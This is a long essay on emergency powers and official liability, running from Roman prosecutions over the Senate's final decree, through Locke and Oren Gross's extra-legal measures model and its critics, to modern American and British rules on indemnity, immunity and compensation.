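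In the years after the killings, mourning Saturninus was more dangerous than having fought him. Cicero mentions that the courts convicted one man for lamenting Saturninus's death in a speech and another for keeping a portrait of him at home. Marius died in 86 BC without ever standing trial for what happened in 100 BC.

In 63 BC, the tribune Titus Labienus, whose uncle had died with Saturninus, charged an elderly senator, Gaius Rabirius, with killing Saturninus. The charge was *perduellio*, an archaic form of treason punishable by crucifixion. In the introduction to his translation, *The Speech of M. T. Cicero in Defence of Caius Rabirius*, C. D. Yonge thought that Julius Caesar was behind the case and wanted to end, or at least curb, the Senate's practice of arming the city by decree. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 37.26*, also treats the prosecution as an attack on the Senate's authority.

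Cicero, who was consul that year, defended Rabirius and complained that Labienus had limited him to half an hour. Another advocate, Hortensius, had already called many witnesses to show that Rabirius did not kill Saturninus. Cicero said he wished he could claim the killing for his client, and admitted that Rabirius had taken up arms to kill Saturninus. He argued that if taking up arms was lawful, so was the killing. The consuls had called the citizens to arms under the Senate's decree, so Rabirius could only join Saturninus, hide, or follow the consuls.

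Cicero then claimed that every adult in Rome that day had armed himself and followed the consuls, so a verdict against Rabirius would condemn them all, including the dead. He asked what Labienus, who wanted to crucify a man for taking up arms, would do to Marius, who had given the order. Cicero meant this as an absurdity, but it was a fair description of the risk. The Senate had addressed its decree to the consuls, and a man who had only answered their call was now on trial for his life.

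The weak point in the defence was Marius's promise. By the time Saturninus was killed, he had surrendered and Marius, as consul, was holding him prisoner. Cicero claimed that if taking up arms was lawful, killing must be too, but that doesn't hold once the man killed is a prisoner. Labienus evidently saw this, because Cicero says he liked to bring up the promise.

Cicero answered that if anybody had broken the promise to Saturninus, Marius had, and that Marius could not have given it without a decree of the Senate. H. G. Hodge, who translated the speech in 1927, objects in a note that the final decree had already given the consuls the necessary power. If the decree changed no law, Cicero and Hodge are both mistaken, because the law already protected Saturninus and his companions, as citizens in custody, from execution without trial. Marius had promised only to do what the law required of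 him, so he did not need the Senate's permission.

In the next chapter, *Roman History, 37.27*, Dio says that Caesar and his relative Lucius Caesar tried Rabirius and condemned him. A praetor had chosen the two judges, although the people should have done so. Rabirius appealed to the people, using the right that had not helped Opimius's prisoners. Dio is sure that the people would have convicted him too. But before they could vote, the praetor Metellus Celer ran up the Janiculum, a hill across the Tiber, and pulled down the military flag.

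Dio's next chapter, *Roman History, 37.28*, explains why this worked. In early times, armed men had guarded the hill while this assembly met outside the walls, in case an enemy attacked. When they lowered the flag and left, the assembly could do no further business. The rule was still in force in 63 BC, long after the danger had passed, so the meeting broke up. Labienus had the right to sue again but did not. In his speech, Cicero boasts of having already forced Labienus to abandon the old procedure. That is hard to fit into this story, so he may have given the speech at a second hearing.

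Cicero calls the case one that had died before Labienus was born. Yet he never argues in the surviving speech that the charge was too old to bring, which suggests that the law set no time limit. Rabirius had followed the consuls as a young man and stood trial when he was old and infirm, after many of those who could have spoken for him had died. But he is the only follower of Marius known to have been prosecuted in those 37 years, and Labienus did not persist. Labienus probably cared more about warning the Senate than about punishing Rabirius. Dio thought the warning would do harm, because reopening acts that the Senate had approved so long ago would encourage people to imitate Saturninus.

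### Cicero

Later that year the Senate passed the decree for Cicero himself. On 8 November, with Catiline present, he reminded the senators how quickly others had acted on it. Opimius had acted before a night passed, and Marius and Valerius within a day, whereas Cicero had left his own decree unused for twenty days. He said that Gaius Gracchus had died "on some mere suspicion of disaffection". That made the precedent more useful against Catiline, since the case against Catiline was much stronger, but it reflected poorly on Opimius. Cicero did not mention in that speech that Opimius had stood trial.

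On 5 December the Senate met to decide what to do with five conspirators Cicero was holding. It met in the temple of Concord, which Opimius had rebuilt after the killings of 121 BC. Cato argued for death, saying that men who confessed to a capital crime should be punished like men caught in the act. Venturini's *L'esilio di Cicerone tra diritto e compromesso politico* describes how Cicero took the majority's vote for death as sufficient authority and had the men strangled in prison. A confession may remove doubt about guilt, but Gaius's law required an order of the people, which Cicero did not have.

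Two tribunes attacked Cicero for the executions almost immediately. The Senate responded by voting him immunity and threatening to declare anyone who prosecuted him a public enemy, which protected him for about four years. But the immunity, like the decree, was defective because the Senate could not make exceptions to the law.

In 58 BC Publius Clodius, an enemy of Cicero's, became tribune and got two laws passed by the people's assembly. According to the historian Velleius, the first denied fire and water to anyone who had killed a Roman citizen who had not been condemned. This was the traditional formula for excluding a person from the community. The law named nobody, but it applied to past killings as well as future ones. Venturini notes that retroactive laws were common at Rome, and thinks Clodius deliberately stressed that this one was retroactive.

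Venturini also argues that the first law merely repeated the old ban in the Twelve Tables. Clodius left open whether a man was "uncondemned" if the Senate had voted for his death. Venturini sees the law as a compromise that neither side wanted to test.

Cicero did not test it either. He put on mourning, appealed to the people for sympathy and left Rome the night before they voted. No prosecutor had charged him, and he did not defend himself in any court. Clodius then carried a second law that named Cicero. It banned him from living within about 400 miles of Italy and allowed anyone who caught him inside that limit to kill him and his hosts. It also confiscated part of his property, ordered the destruction of his house and two of his villas, and contained clauses designed to stop anyone from proposing its repeal.

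On 17 August Cicero wrote to his friend Atticus from Thessalonica, in northern Greece, that he had been blind. He said the first law had done him no harm, and he could have praised it or ignored it. He had brought the danger on himself by going into mourning and pleading with the people before anyone had accused him by name. Venturini thinks Cicero had by then studied the law's text carefully and understood it correctly. But even if Cicero had stayed calm, he might not have been safe for long. Clodius had armed gangs and a tribune's right to prosecute, and the first law did not stop him from naming Cicero whenever he chose.

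The immunity the Senate had granted Cicero protected him only until his enemies were strong enough to have the people pass a law. Venturini cites Dio's view that the first law was really aimed at the whole Senate, since the senators had voted for the executions. But the second law punished only Cicero, who had carried them out.

Cicero could return only if another law recalled him. In *Pro Sestio*, a speech of 56 BC, he describes the first serious attempt to pass one, on 23 January 57 BC. Armed men occupied the Forum during the night, attacked the tribune who was proposing the recall, and killed some of his supporters. Cicero's brother escaped only by sheltering behind slaves and freedmen until dark. According to Cicero, people mopped up the blood with sponges. The people voted for his return that August, despite the clauses Clodius had written to prevent it.

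### Liability, politics and violence

It is hard to find a case here that the legal argument clearly decided. The people acquitted Opimius just after he had destroyed Gaius's party. Rabirius came close to death when popular politicians wanted to humble the Senate, and he escaped because a colleague of Cicero's lowered a flag, which stopped the vote. Cicero went into exile when Clodius was strong and came home when Clodius's opponents had enough support.

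McKnight finds something similar in the standing courts that tried most political offences between 80 and 50 BC. Their judges, usually about fifty, swore to decide according to law but voted without giving reasons, and Cicero regularly urged them to consider the good of the state. She concludes that such trials could become "arenas of political judgment" and that the courts did little to restrain the powerful. Opimius and Rabirius were tried before the people's assembly, which had even less reason than those courts to keep law and politics apart.

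Still, Scaevola's refusal, Popillius's flight and Cicero's return to the Senate for a specific vote suggest that the threat of prosecution affected how people behaved. It seems to have worked best on cautious men. Opimius knew about Gaius's two-year-old law and ignored it. A ruthless consul might even have concluded from Opimius's acquittal that it was safest to kill so many opponents that nobody would be left to convict him.

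Harriet Flower makes a broader criticism in her 2010 book *Roman Republics*, that the decree helped make political violence normal. She argues that once the Senate had backed a consul who killed his opponents, and the people had acquitted him, force became an accepted alternative to bargaining. The dates are at least consistent with this, since the Senate certainly used the decree twice in its first forty years and then six times between 63 and 47 BC. But by then ambitious men commanded large private followings and loyal armies, which could explain both the violence and the decrees.

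The usual reply is that Rome, without police, had few alternatives. Its courts were slow, and an armed crowd could break up a trial. Cicero makes the same argument in *Pro Sestio*, using the example of the tribune Milo, who first tried to prosecute Clodius for violence and raised his own force only after a consul, a praetor and another tribune had blocked the case by edict. Cicero says that force must rule where people will not accept law. He had a strong motive to say this, since he was defending a man accused of keeping an armed gang, but the street fighting was real.

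This answer works well for Opimius's attack on the Aventine and Marius's siege of the Capitol, but much less well for the prisoners. Opimius had already won when he began his executions, and the five men strangled on Cicero's orders were unarmed and under guard. Their friends might have tried to free them, and a city without police might have struggled to prevent it. That risk was a reason to guard them more heavily or move them out of Rome, and Caesar had proposed holding them in towns around Italy.

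Not every decree ended in a massacre. In 62 BC Caesar and the tribune Metellus Nepos backed down, and both later became consul. Ten years later Pompey had enough troops to restore order in Rome without large-scale killings. Milo, whose men had murdered Clodius, then stood trial under Pompey's new law against violence.

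## The case for acting outside the law and being judged afterwards

Roman consuls came to use force first and answer for it later because the Senate could encourage them but could not protect them. Nobody designed this arrangement, but some modern lawyers think that adopting a version of it on purpose could serve a democracy better than either rigid rules or generous emergency powers. The law professor Oren Gross published the best-known argument for it soon after the September 11 attacks, starting from an idea of John Locke's.

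### Locke's prerogative

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (around 1690), Locke defines prerogative as "nothing but the power of doing public good without a rule". A ruler with this power may act where no law applies, and sometimes against the letter of the law. Locke thought governments needed it because legislatures do not sit all the time, are too large to act quickly and cannot foresee every accident. For example, obeying the law strictly would do harm if it prevented people from pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door. Locke adds that a ruler should be able to pardon people whose illegal acts deserve a reward.

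Locke is less helpful on who decides whether the ruler has used the power well. He expects people to tolerate prerogative while it visibly does them good. If a dispute arises, he thinks the act's tendency to help or harm them will "easily decide" it. But he later concedes that there can be "no judge on earth" between a ruler and a legislature that only the ruler can summon. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt. He also sees a danger in good rulers, because people let them stretch the law without complaint and their successors then claim the same freedom as a right.

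### Gross's model

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, keeps Locke's view that officials must sometimes act outside the law, but he wants the public to actually decide each case. He calls his proposal the extra-legal measures model.

1. An official believes that only an unlawful act will protect the public from a catastrophe, and commits it.
2. He discloses what he did, admits that it was unlawful and gives his reasons.
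3. The public, directly or through its representatives, ratifies the act or rejects it.
4. If the public rejects the act, he may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. If it makes no decision, he remains liable.

A legislature can ratify the action by passing an act of indemnity, and Gross thinks voters can do so by re-electing an official who has been frank with them. A prosecutor who drops the case, a jury that refuses to convict or a president who grants a pardon can achieve much the same result. Ratification does not necessarily make the action lawful or prevent the victims from obtaining compensation. Under this model, San Francisco could have forgiven Geary and still paid Surocco for his house.

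Gross borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free of serious wrong. His example is a prisoner who has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall. Torturing her might save thousands of people, and an official might rightly decide he has to do it, but it would still be a wrong for which he must answer. Locke had treated a good purpose as settling both questions.

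Thomas Jefferson came close to following the model as president. After a British warship attacked the American *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess, he bought munitions with money that Congress had not appropriated. He then told Congress and asked for its approval, and members of all parties broadly accepted the principle. He was less open about the Louisiana Purchase of 1803. As Gross notes, he admitted in a private letter that he believed it went beyond the Constitution.

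Gross also relies on *Little v. Barreme*, a U.S. Supreme Court case of 1804. During hostilities with France, Congress had allowed the president to order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them, and Captain George Little seized a Danish vessel leaving one. The Court made Little pay damages, holding that the president's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass". Congress later reimbursed him with interest. Gross sees this as the separation he wants, in which a court upholds the law and a legislature forgives the man who broke it. But Little is an awkward example of deliberate lawbreaking, since he was obeying his president and nothing in Gross's account suggests that he thought he was acting illegally.

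### The two alternatives

Gross's model competes with two others. Under the one he calls Business as Usual, the law does not change in an emergency. Justice Davis took this position in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), writing that the U.S. Constitution applied equally in war and peace. Gross finds this model naive or hypocritical, because governments facing a grave threat break the rules anyway. Israel's General Security Service, for example, used force on suspects when the law restricted how it could interrogate them. In 1987 an official commission said that a state that knowingly ignores such conduct could fairly be accused of hypocrisy.

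Gross uses the term "accommodation" for adapting the law to emergencies. Legislatures pass special statutes, courts read rights more narrowly, or presidents claim that the constitution already gives them emergency powers. Gross objects mainly that such powers outlast the danger and spread to other matters. Israel's government received the power to issue emergency regulations in 1948 and at first used it sparingly, mostly for security. From 1974 it used the power almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. In the United States, a Senate committee reported in 1974 that nearly 470 emergency laws were still in force.

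Gross thinks ordinary law is safer if emergency measures stay illegal. He cites Justice Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), a case about the removal of people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Jackson argued that an unconstitutional military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, but that once a court approves it, the principle behind it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Gross adds that judges could safely interpret rights broadly if they knew officials might still break the law in a true catastrophe.

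This is probably the most attractive part of Gross's case, but the Roman evidence counts against it. The people changed no law when they acquitted Opimius, yet Cicero cited him as a precedent 58 years later. Gross accepts that an illegal act can set a political precedent and claims only that its illegality gives the ordinary legal system extra protection. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than his talk of keeping the legal system clean suggests.

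### What uncertainty does

The model depends on the official not knowing whether the public will forgive him. In 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. He paid a $1,000 fine out of his own pocket, and Congress took 29 years to repay it. Gross thinks the prospect of such treatment, and of having to explain themselves in public, would stop officials from breaking the law for convenience but leave them free to break it when the stakes were high enough.

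A small model with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose an official acts only when the value he places on acting, *b*, exceeds *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that somebody holds him liable and *L* is the penalty. If *L* is 100 and *q* is 0.5, he acts only when *b* exceeds 50. If a respected body endorses action in advance, lowering *q* to 0.2, the threshold falls to 20. If a statute protects him so well that *q* falls to 0.02, the threshold is 2.

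Suppose he faces eight alarms, four real and four false. He can't tell at the time which are real, although the real ones tend to look more serious. He values acting on the real ones at 90, 60, 35 and 15, and on the false ones at 55, 30, 12 and 5.

| Situation | *q* | Acts when *b* exceeds | Responses to real emergencies | Responses to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.5 | 50 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
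| Endorsement | 0.2 | 20 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Protective statute | 0.02 | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With no support, the official ignores half of the real emergencies. With the endorsement, he responds to one more but also makes one more mistake. With the statute, he responds to the last and mildest one as well, but makes two further mistakes. The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A threshold of 2 may be right if a missed emergency kills people and a false alarm inconveniences them for a day, but even 50 may be too low if a false alarm means that the official kills innocent citizens.

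The value of *b* depends on what the official cares about, which need not be the public good. A consul who wanted a rival dead might put *b* at 200 and act at every threshold in the table.

The table also uses the same *q* whether or not the danger was real. People who judge afterwards know more than the official did, so they can treat the two cases differently. If they punish 20% of officials whose emergency turns out to be real and 80% of those who acted on a false alarm, an official who is 90% sure of the danger faces a *q* of 0.26 and acts above 26. One who is only 30% sure faces a *q* of 0.62 and acts above 62. An official who doubts his evidence therefore needs a much stronger reason to act, as one would want. But this works only if the judges go by the evidence, and the Roman verdicts seem to have depended more on who was in power.

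### Legality and Carl Schmitt

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has been Gross's most persistent critic. His broader worry about emergency power appears in his discussion of Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist who argued in 1948 that a temporary dictatorship could be constitutional if it met eleven conditions. Two of these were that the dictatorship must be necessary and that the person who declares it must not be the person who holds the power. Yet Rossiter's greatest example, Abraham Lincoln, appointed himself. Dyzenhaus replies in *Constitution of Law* (2006) that if the dictator judges what is necessary, necessity is only something for him to consider and does not limit him. Gross's official also decides for himself that the emergency justifies an illegal act.

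In *The compulsion of legality* (2009), Dyzenhaus argues that anyone who gives up on governing through law in an emergency ends up in one of two bad positions. Either the political elite does what it wants under a veneer of legality, or one has to admit that law does not ultimately bind the sovereign. Critics have accused Gross of putting officials in a "legal black hole".

Gross answers that his official always remains subject to the law. Necessity does not make the act legal, the ordinary penalties apply unless somebody lifts them, and by admitting that he broke a rule the official acknowledges that the rule still exists. Gross's later chapter, *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2009), begins with a quotation about whether such a heavy burden would deter officials in all but the most extraordinary circumstances: "The answer is of course yes, that's the point."

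Gross has the stronger argument on this narrow issue. Rossiter's dictator uses lawful powers, while Gross's official commits what may be a crime and has no special defence. But the law restrains the official only if someone is willing and able to apply it, so Dyzenhaus's worry now applies to whoever judges the official.

The same point determines how close Gross is to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the state of exception. For Schmitt, one person decides both that there is an emergency and what to do about it, and the law does not constrain him. Gross had already written an article on Schmitt, *The Normless and Exceptionless Exception* (2000). He considers the theory partly accurate as a description of how states behave but unsound as a guide to how they should. He accepts Schmitt's premise that general rules presuppose a normal situation,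 but holds that officials still face constraints once that situation breaks down.

Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, also distance the model from political realism, the view that law has little to do with the survival of states. They quote the American statesman Dean Acheson, who said of the Cuban missile crisis that "the survival of states is not a matter of law". Gross's official, unlike Acheson's state or Schmitt's sovereign, does not have the final say. This difference is only formal, though, if he can pardon himself, control the prosecutors or intimidate the legislature.

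### A frightened majority

Even an independent public may forgive too easily. Chesterman (2007), in *Secrets and Lies*, cites Dyzenhaus's observation that a population afraid of terrorism is likely to approve illegal acts afterwards, and that officials will come to expect this approval. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Gross himself, who describes research suggesting that frightened people focus on the worst outcome, ignore how unlikely it is and give too little weight to the long-term harm to their freedoms.

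He replies that a legislature reviewing the act later does so without the pressure of the crisis, and that people who have to vote on what an official did in their name can't claim they never knew. He adds that the more important the rule an official breaks, the less the official can count on forgiveness, and that if the public no longer cares about liberty, no other system will protect it either.

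The reply about timing is the strongest, but it is hard to reconcile with Gross's own argument that emergencies rarely end cleanly. If the fear lasts for years, legislators will still feel it when they vote. None of this does much to protect minorities either. The people who suffer from an emergency measure are often not the people whose approval the official needs, and Gross concedes that his model puts no limit on what a majority may ratify.

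Chesterman also doubts that elections can ratify anything so specific. Republicans won more votes in 2004 and Democrats did in 2006, but he thinks it would be absurd to conclude that Americans first approved of abuses of power and then changed their minds.

Forgiveness can also become routine without any fear. American courts can hold federal officials personally liable for violating constitutional rights, but Gross acknowledges that the government practically always pays the damages for them. An official who knows this may dread the lawsuit but has little reason to worry about the damages.

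### Secret acts

The public can't judge an act it never hears about. Chesterman tests Gross's model against three American programmes from the years after September 11.

- **Harsh interrogation.** In August 2002 a Justice Department memorandum defined torture so narrowly that physical pain had to match that of organ failure or death. The government did not mean to publish it. A newspaper reported mistreatment that December, but real public debate began only when photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison leaked in April 2004.
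- **Secret detention.** The CIA held about a hundred people in secret prisons abroad under a presidential order of September 2001. After the *Washington Post* described the system in November 2005, the agency asked for a criminal investigation into the leak. President Bush first acknowledged the prisons in September 2006.
- **Warrantless surveillance.** The National Security Agency intercepted calls without the warrants that a 1978 law required, although the court that issued them had refused only five of almost 19,000 requests. The *New York Times* learned of the programme in 2004 and, at the government's urging, held the story for more than a year.

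Officials in these cases either claimed that their actions were legal or denied taking them. None admitted to breaking the law and asked for forgiveness. Chesterman gives several reasons to expect this. Disclosure may ruin the operation or damage the country's reputation, and intelligence officers do not stand for election. Above all, an admission would serve as a confession in any later trial.

In the illustration, an official has a strong temptation to hide his act. If he discloses it, *q* is 0.5. If he hides it and has a one in ten chance of being found out, *q* drops to 0.05, and he acts above 5 instead of 50. Gross could fairly say that these officials did not follow his model, so their conduct does not refute it. But he needs some way to make officials disclose, and he admits in a footnote that an official might decide to override the duty of candour along with the rest of the law.

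The objection has less force where an act is impossible to hide. Everyone in San Francisco could see that Geary had blown up a house, and a regulator that switched off a widely used AI service could hardly hide that. Even then, officials may be open about what they did without admitting that it was illegal. *Legality and Morality in International Law* (Westbrook, 2019) applies Gross's model to the missile strikes on Syria by the United States in 2017, and by the United States, Britain and France in 2018, after chemical attacks on civilians. Most international lawyers thought the strikes unlawful. More than thirty governments expressed support for the 2018 strikes, generally without calling them lawful, and about a dozen called them illegal. Westbrook treats this support as a kind of ratification, with other states acting as the public.

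The reactions resemble what Gross describes, but his account also requires the acting governments to admit that they broke the law, and they did not. Britain insisted that the 2018 strikes were lawful, and all three governments argued that their actions were legitimate. They also had little to fear from a hostile verdict.

Chesterman would replace ratification with mitigation. A court would convict the official, then impose a light penalty if the circumstances deserved it. In *R v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy received death sentences, which Queen Victoria reduced to six months in prison. This approach upholds the rule and ensures that somebody outside the executive examines the facts. Chesterman thinks the threat of conviction will improve officials' behaviour more than the hope of approval would, though he does not expect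 the approach to make them any more candid.

### Endorsement beforehand and ratification afterwards

The Senate passed the final decree before the consul acted, whereas under Gross's proposal the public decides after the official has acted and explained himself. The Senate therefore endorsed whatever the consul might do, and its support for Opimius covered both his attack on the Aventine and his executions of prisoners. A public that voted afterwards could have forgiven the attack and punished the executions.

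The decree was at least an explicit vote, unlike the tacit consent on which Locke relied. It could also help the consul raise a force in time, which later ratification cannot do. And it required others to consider the danger before anyone got hurt. This partly meets Rossiter's condition about who declares the emergency, although the consul himself brought the proposal.

An endorsement can also bias the later judgment, because people who publicly called for action have a reason to defend the man who took it. The senators voted for the executions in 63 BC and then voted to give Cicero immunity. The risk of liability can restrain people only if a different body judges them. In Captain Little's case, the president gave the order, a court ruled against it and Congress decided whether to forgive Little. Rome also separated these roles, since the people's assembly, not the Senate, acquitted Opimius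 and recalled Cicero. But both consuls maintained that they had acted lawfully, so neither admitted breaking the law, as Gross's model requires.

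## How modern law treats officials who exceed their powers in an emergency

When an official exceeds his powers in an emergency and somebody loses property or liberty, the official, the government or the victim must bear the loss. In Captain Little's case, the officer bore it first, and then the government took it over after a vote of Congress. Gross admires this outcome. Legislatures and judges have since developed other ways to assign such losses, and several protect the official by leaving the victim with the loss.

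### Personal liability

Early American officers were personally liable for damages when they exceeded their duties. Donahue (2025) argues that the framers and ratifiers of the U.S. Constitution left the subject out of the text because they expected common-law rules like this to regulate officials.

Little's case shows how strict the rules could be. On 2 December 1799 his frigate captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship he suspected was really American, on its way from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to St Thomas. He was following an order from the navy secretary that wrongly extended the Act of Congress to ships leaving French ports. The order had come in a letter with a copy of the Act. Chief Justice Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Little v. Barreme*, conceded that the government's reading would have made the Act work much better, because ships could easily evade a rule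 that applied in only one direction.

Marshall admitted that he had first thought the government's instructions could excuse Little from paying damages, even though they could not make the seizure lawful, because armed forces depend on obedience. The ship's owner would then have had a claim against the United States, for the two governments to negotiate. Marshall's colleagues persuaded him that he was wrong. Little's suspicion that the ship was American did not help him either, because the Act would not have let him seize even an American ship on that voyage.

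Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell lost a similar case, *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851). During the Mexican War, the merchant Manuel Harmony followed the American army into Mexico with wagons full of goods. Mitchell, acting on his commander's orders, forced him to take the goods on an expedition to Chihuahua, partly to keep the enemy from getting them. Harmony lost the goods when the army abandoned the city, and a jury awarded him more than $90,000 in damages from Mitchell.

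The Supreme Court upheld the award. Chief Justice Taney accepted that an officer may seize or destroy private property when the danger is immediate or the need is too urgent to wait. The government must then compensate the owner, and the officer has done nothing wrong. Courts should judge the officer on the facts as they appeared to him at the time, so he is not liable if he reasonably relied on a false report. But he must prove that he had reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency. An honest wish to serve the public is not enough, because "it is the emergency that gives the right." The Court found the risk that the enemy would get Harmony's goods too remote to justify seizing them, and held that the order from Mitchell's commander was no defence.

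Taney's rule protected an officer who made a reasonable mistake but left it to a court to decide what was reasonable. It falls between the two rules in the lawsuit over the New York fire of 1835. Under the common law, the person who acted bore the risk of a mistake, while the statute made the mayor's judgment conclusive.

### Reimbursing the officer or cancelling the claim

Congress reimbursed Little through an act dated 17 January 1807 (*Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*), seven years after the seizure and almost three after the judgment. It appears to have covered Mitchell's damages too.

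Before the Civil War, federal officers who incurred liability in the line of duty could petition Congress to reimburse them through a private bill, a statute for one named person. *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) found that Congress regularly granted these petitions. Nobody could sue the United States without its consent, but a victim could sue the officer, and Congress could then reimburse the officer. The Treasury could thus compensate victims indirectly, and James Madison and John Marshall, among others, regarded the government's immunity from suit as little more than a formality.

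In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), the jurist A. V. Dicey defined British acts of indemnity as statutes that make past illegal acts legal or free the people who committed them from liability. His main examples followed suspensions of habeas corpus, the procedure prisoners use to make the government justify their detention in court. A suspension stopped prisoners from using the procedure but did not make an unlawful arrest lawful, so officials still needed Parliament to protect them afterwards. Dicey thought this kept officials careful, because they could not know the terms of the act in advance, and Parliament might refuse to protect anyone who had grossly abused his power.

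The terms of an indemnity act sometimes affected whether an official was held liable. During the Irish rebellion of 1798, the sheriff of Tipperary, Thomas Judkin-Fitzgerald, had a French teacher named Wright flogged after finding a note in French on him. The Irish parliament had passed an indemnity act, but the judges told the jury that it protected an official only if he had acted honestly and made what inquiries he could. The jury awarded Wright £500.

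In 1865, Governor Edward Eyre of Jamaica put down a rising at Morant Bay under martial law, and a royal commission later counted 439 deaths. Eyre's forces imprisoned and flogged Alexander Phillips, who later sued Eyre in England. But Jamaica's legislature had passed an act of indemnity, which required and received Eyre's own assent as governor. In *Phillips v Eyre* (1870) the English judges held that the act barred the claim. The uncertainty about indemnity that Dicey described can hardly restrain an official who has to approve his own.

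The United States adopted the British form during the Civil War. President Lincoln had suspended habeas corpus on his own authority, and soldiers had arrested large numbers of civilians. In July 1861 he told Congress that he had taken his first emergency measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them (quoted in McCardle 2022, *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*). In 1863 Congress protected the officers by making an order given under the president's authority a defence to civil and criminal cases over wartime arrests and seizures, which left people the army had wrongly imprisoned to bear the loss themselves. *The Indemnity Act of 1863*, a study in the *Michigan Law Review*, treats this protection as the inevitable result of subjecting civilians to military authority, since the officers would otherwise have faced prosecution and lawsuits for invading private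 rights.

"Indemnity" can mean either reimbursing an officer for the damages he pays or cancelling the victim's claim against him. Suppose ten officers each unlawfully cause a $10,000 loss, and the legislature helps nine of them. If it reimburses the nine, the victims receive the full $100,000, of which the Treasury pays $90,000 and the tenth officer $10,000. If it cancels the claims against the nine, the victims receive only $10,000 and bear the other $90,000 themselves. Each officer has the same one in ten chance of paying either way, so the two arrangements should influence his decision to act in much the same way.

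Immunity granted in advance also leaves the loss with the victim. But the official knows before he acts that he is protected, which removes the uncertainty that Dicey and Gross both valued. The legislature must write the rule before it knows the facts, whereas a legislature that waits can reimburse an official who made an honest mistake and refuse one who acted maliciously. Under a system of reimbursement, a court has normally decided whether the official broke the law before he asks to be reimbursed. Pfander and Hunt point out that modern American courts, when they apply official immunity, often don't decide that question.

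These differences shrink once the legislature routinely reimburses officers, but the victim still gets paid, and the officer may have to find the money years before the legislature repays it.

McCardle's further objection to forgiveness by the legislature is that a judgment publicly restores the dignity of a person the state has wronged, and that this restoration is worth less in a society that treats court rulings as open to political correction. His example is a victim who wins damages, after which the legislature passes an indemnity act. The objection is strong against acts like Jamaica's but much weaker against Little's private bill, which left the judgment standing and changed only who paid it.

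### Public necessity and the owner's loss

Surocco received no compensation for his San Francisco house because the court decided that Geary had done nothing wrong. The California judges said the right to destroy a house in a fire's path came from natural rights older than any government. They reasoned that anyone could have exercised it, so Geary had not used the state's power to take land for public purposes, which would have required compensation. The judges added that the legislature could provide for payment in such cases, and hoped that it would.

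The law could excuse Geary without leaving Surocco to bear the loss. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wondered whether the old fire cases rested "as much upon tradition as upon principle". The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and it does not mention emergencies.

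The Supreme Court has nevertheless kept the exception. In December 1941 the American army demolished oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles the army used or destroyed but not for the terminals, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Court held that the government owed nothing more.

British forces did much the same in Burma in 1942. The House of Lords held in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964) that the Crown had acted lawfully but had to compensate the owners. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively abolished the right to compensation, so neither group of owners was compensated for these losses.

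The American exception is less secure than it was. In 2020, police in McKinney, Texas, did more than $50,000 of damage to Vicki Baker's house while trying to reach an armed fugitive. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the Fifth Amendment did not require the city to pay, because the damage had been necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2024, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the question was important and that the Court had not settled it.

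A regulator that halted an AI service would usually deprive the operator of the use of its property for a time without destroying it, and American courts treat that more leniently than physical seizure. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. All three factors would probably weigh against a developer whose model recommended dangerous doses of medicine, but a hospital that merely relied on the model has no obvious property interest in it.

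The US government may owe compensation for an act that it had no power to carry out, even though an official's unauthorised act is traditionally treated as his own. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions. The Supreme Court blocked the ban in August 2021, concluding that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its statutory power. Landlords then sued the government for compensation, claiming that the ban had taken their property. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let the claim proceed because the agency had acted in good faith within the normal scope of its duties. The court did not decide that the ban had actually taken the landlords' property. If other courts follow the decision, taxpayers could end up paying for a regulator's overreach instead of the officials who ordered it.

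### Suing a federal official today

Suppose a federal official with no statutory power orders a cloud host to cut off an AI service, and the service's operator loses a month's revenue. Under the law of 1804, the operator could have sued the official personally, but today it would face several obstacles.

If someone sues a federal official for an ordinary wrong such as negligence or trespass, the Westfall Act of 1988 allows the Attorney General to certify that the official was acting within the scope of his employment. The United States then replaces him as the defendant. A court can review that certification, but the scope of employment is broad and can include acts the official had no right to do. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the official stays protected even when an exception prevents the victim from recovering anything from the government.

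The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for many wrongs that would make a private person liable, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused his discretion. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the exclusion applies only if the official had a choice to make and the choice was of a kind that involves public policy, so it does not cover an official who disobeyed a statute, regulation or policy that specified what he had to do.

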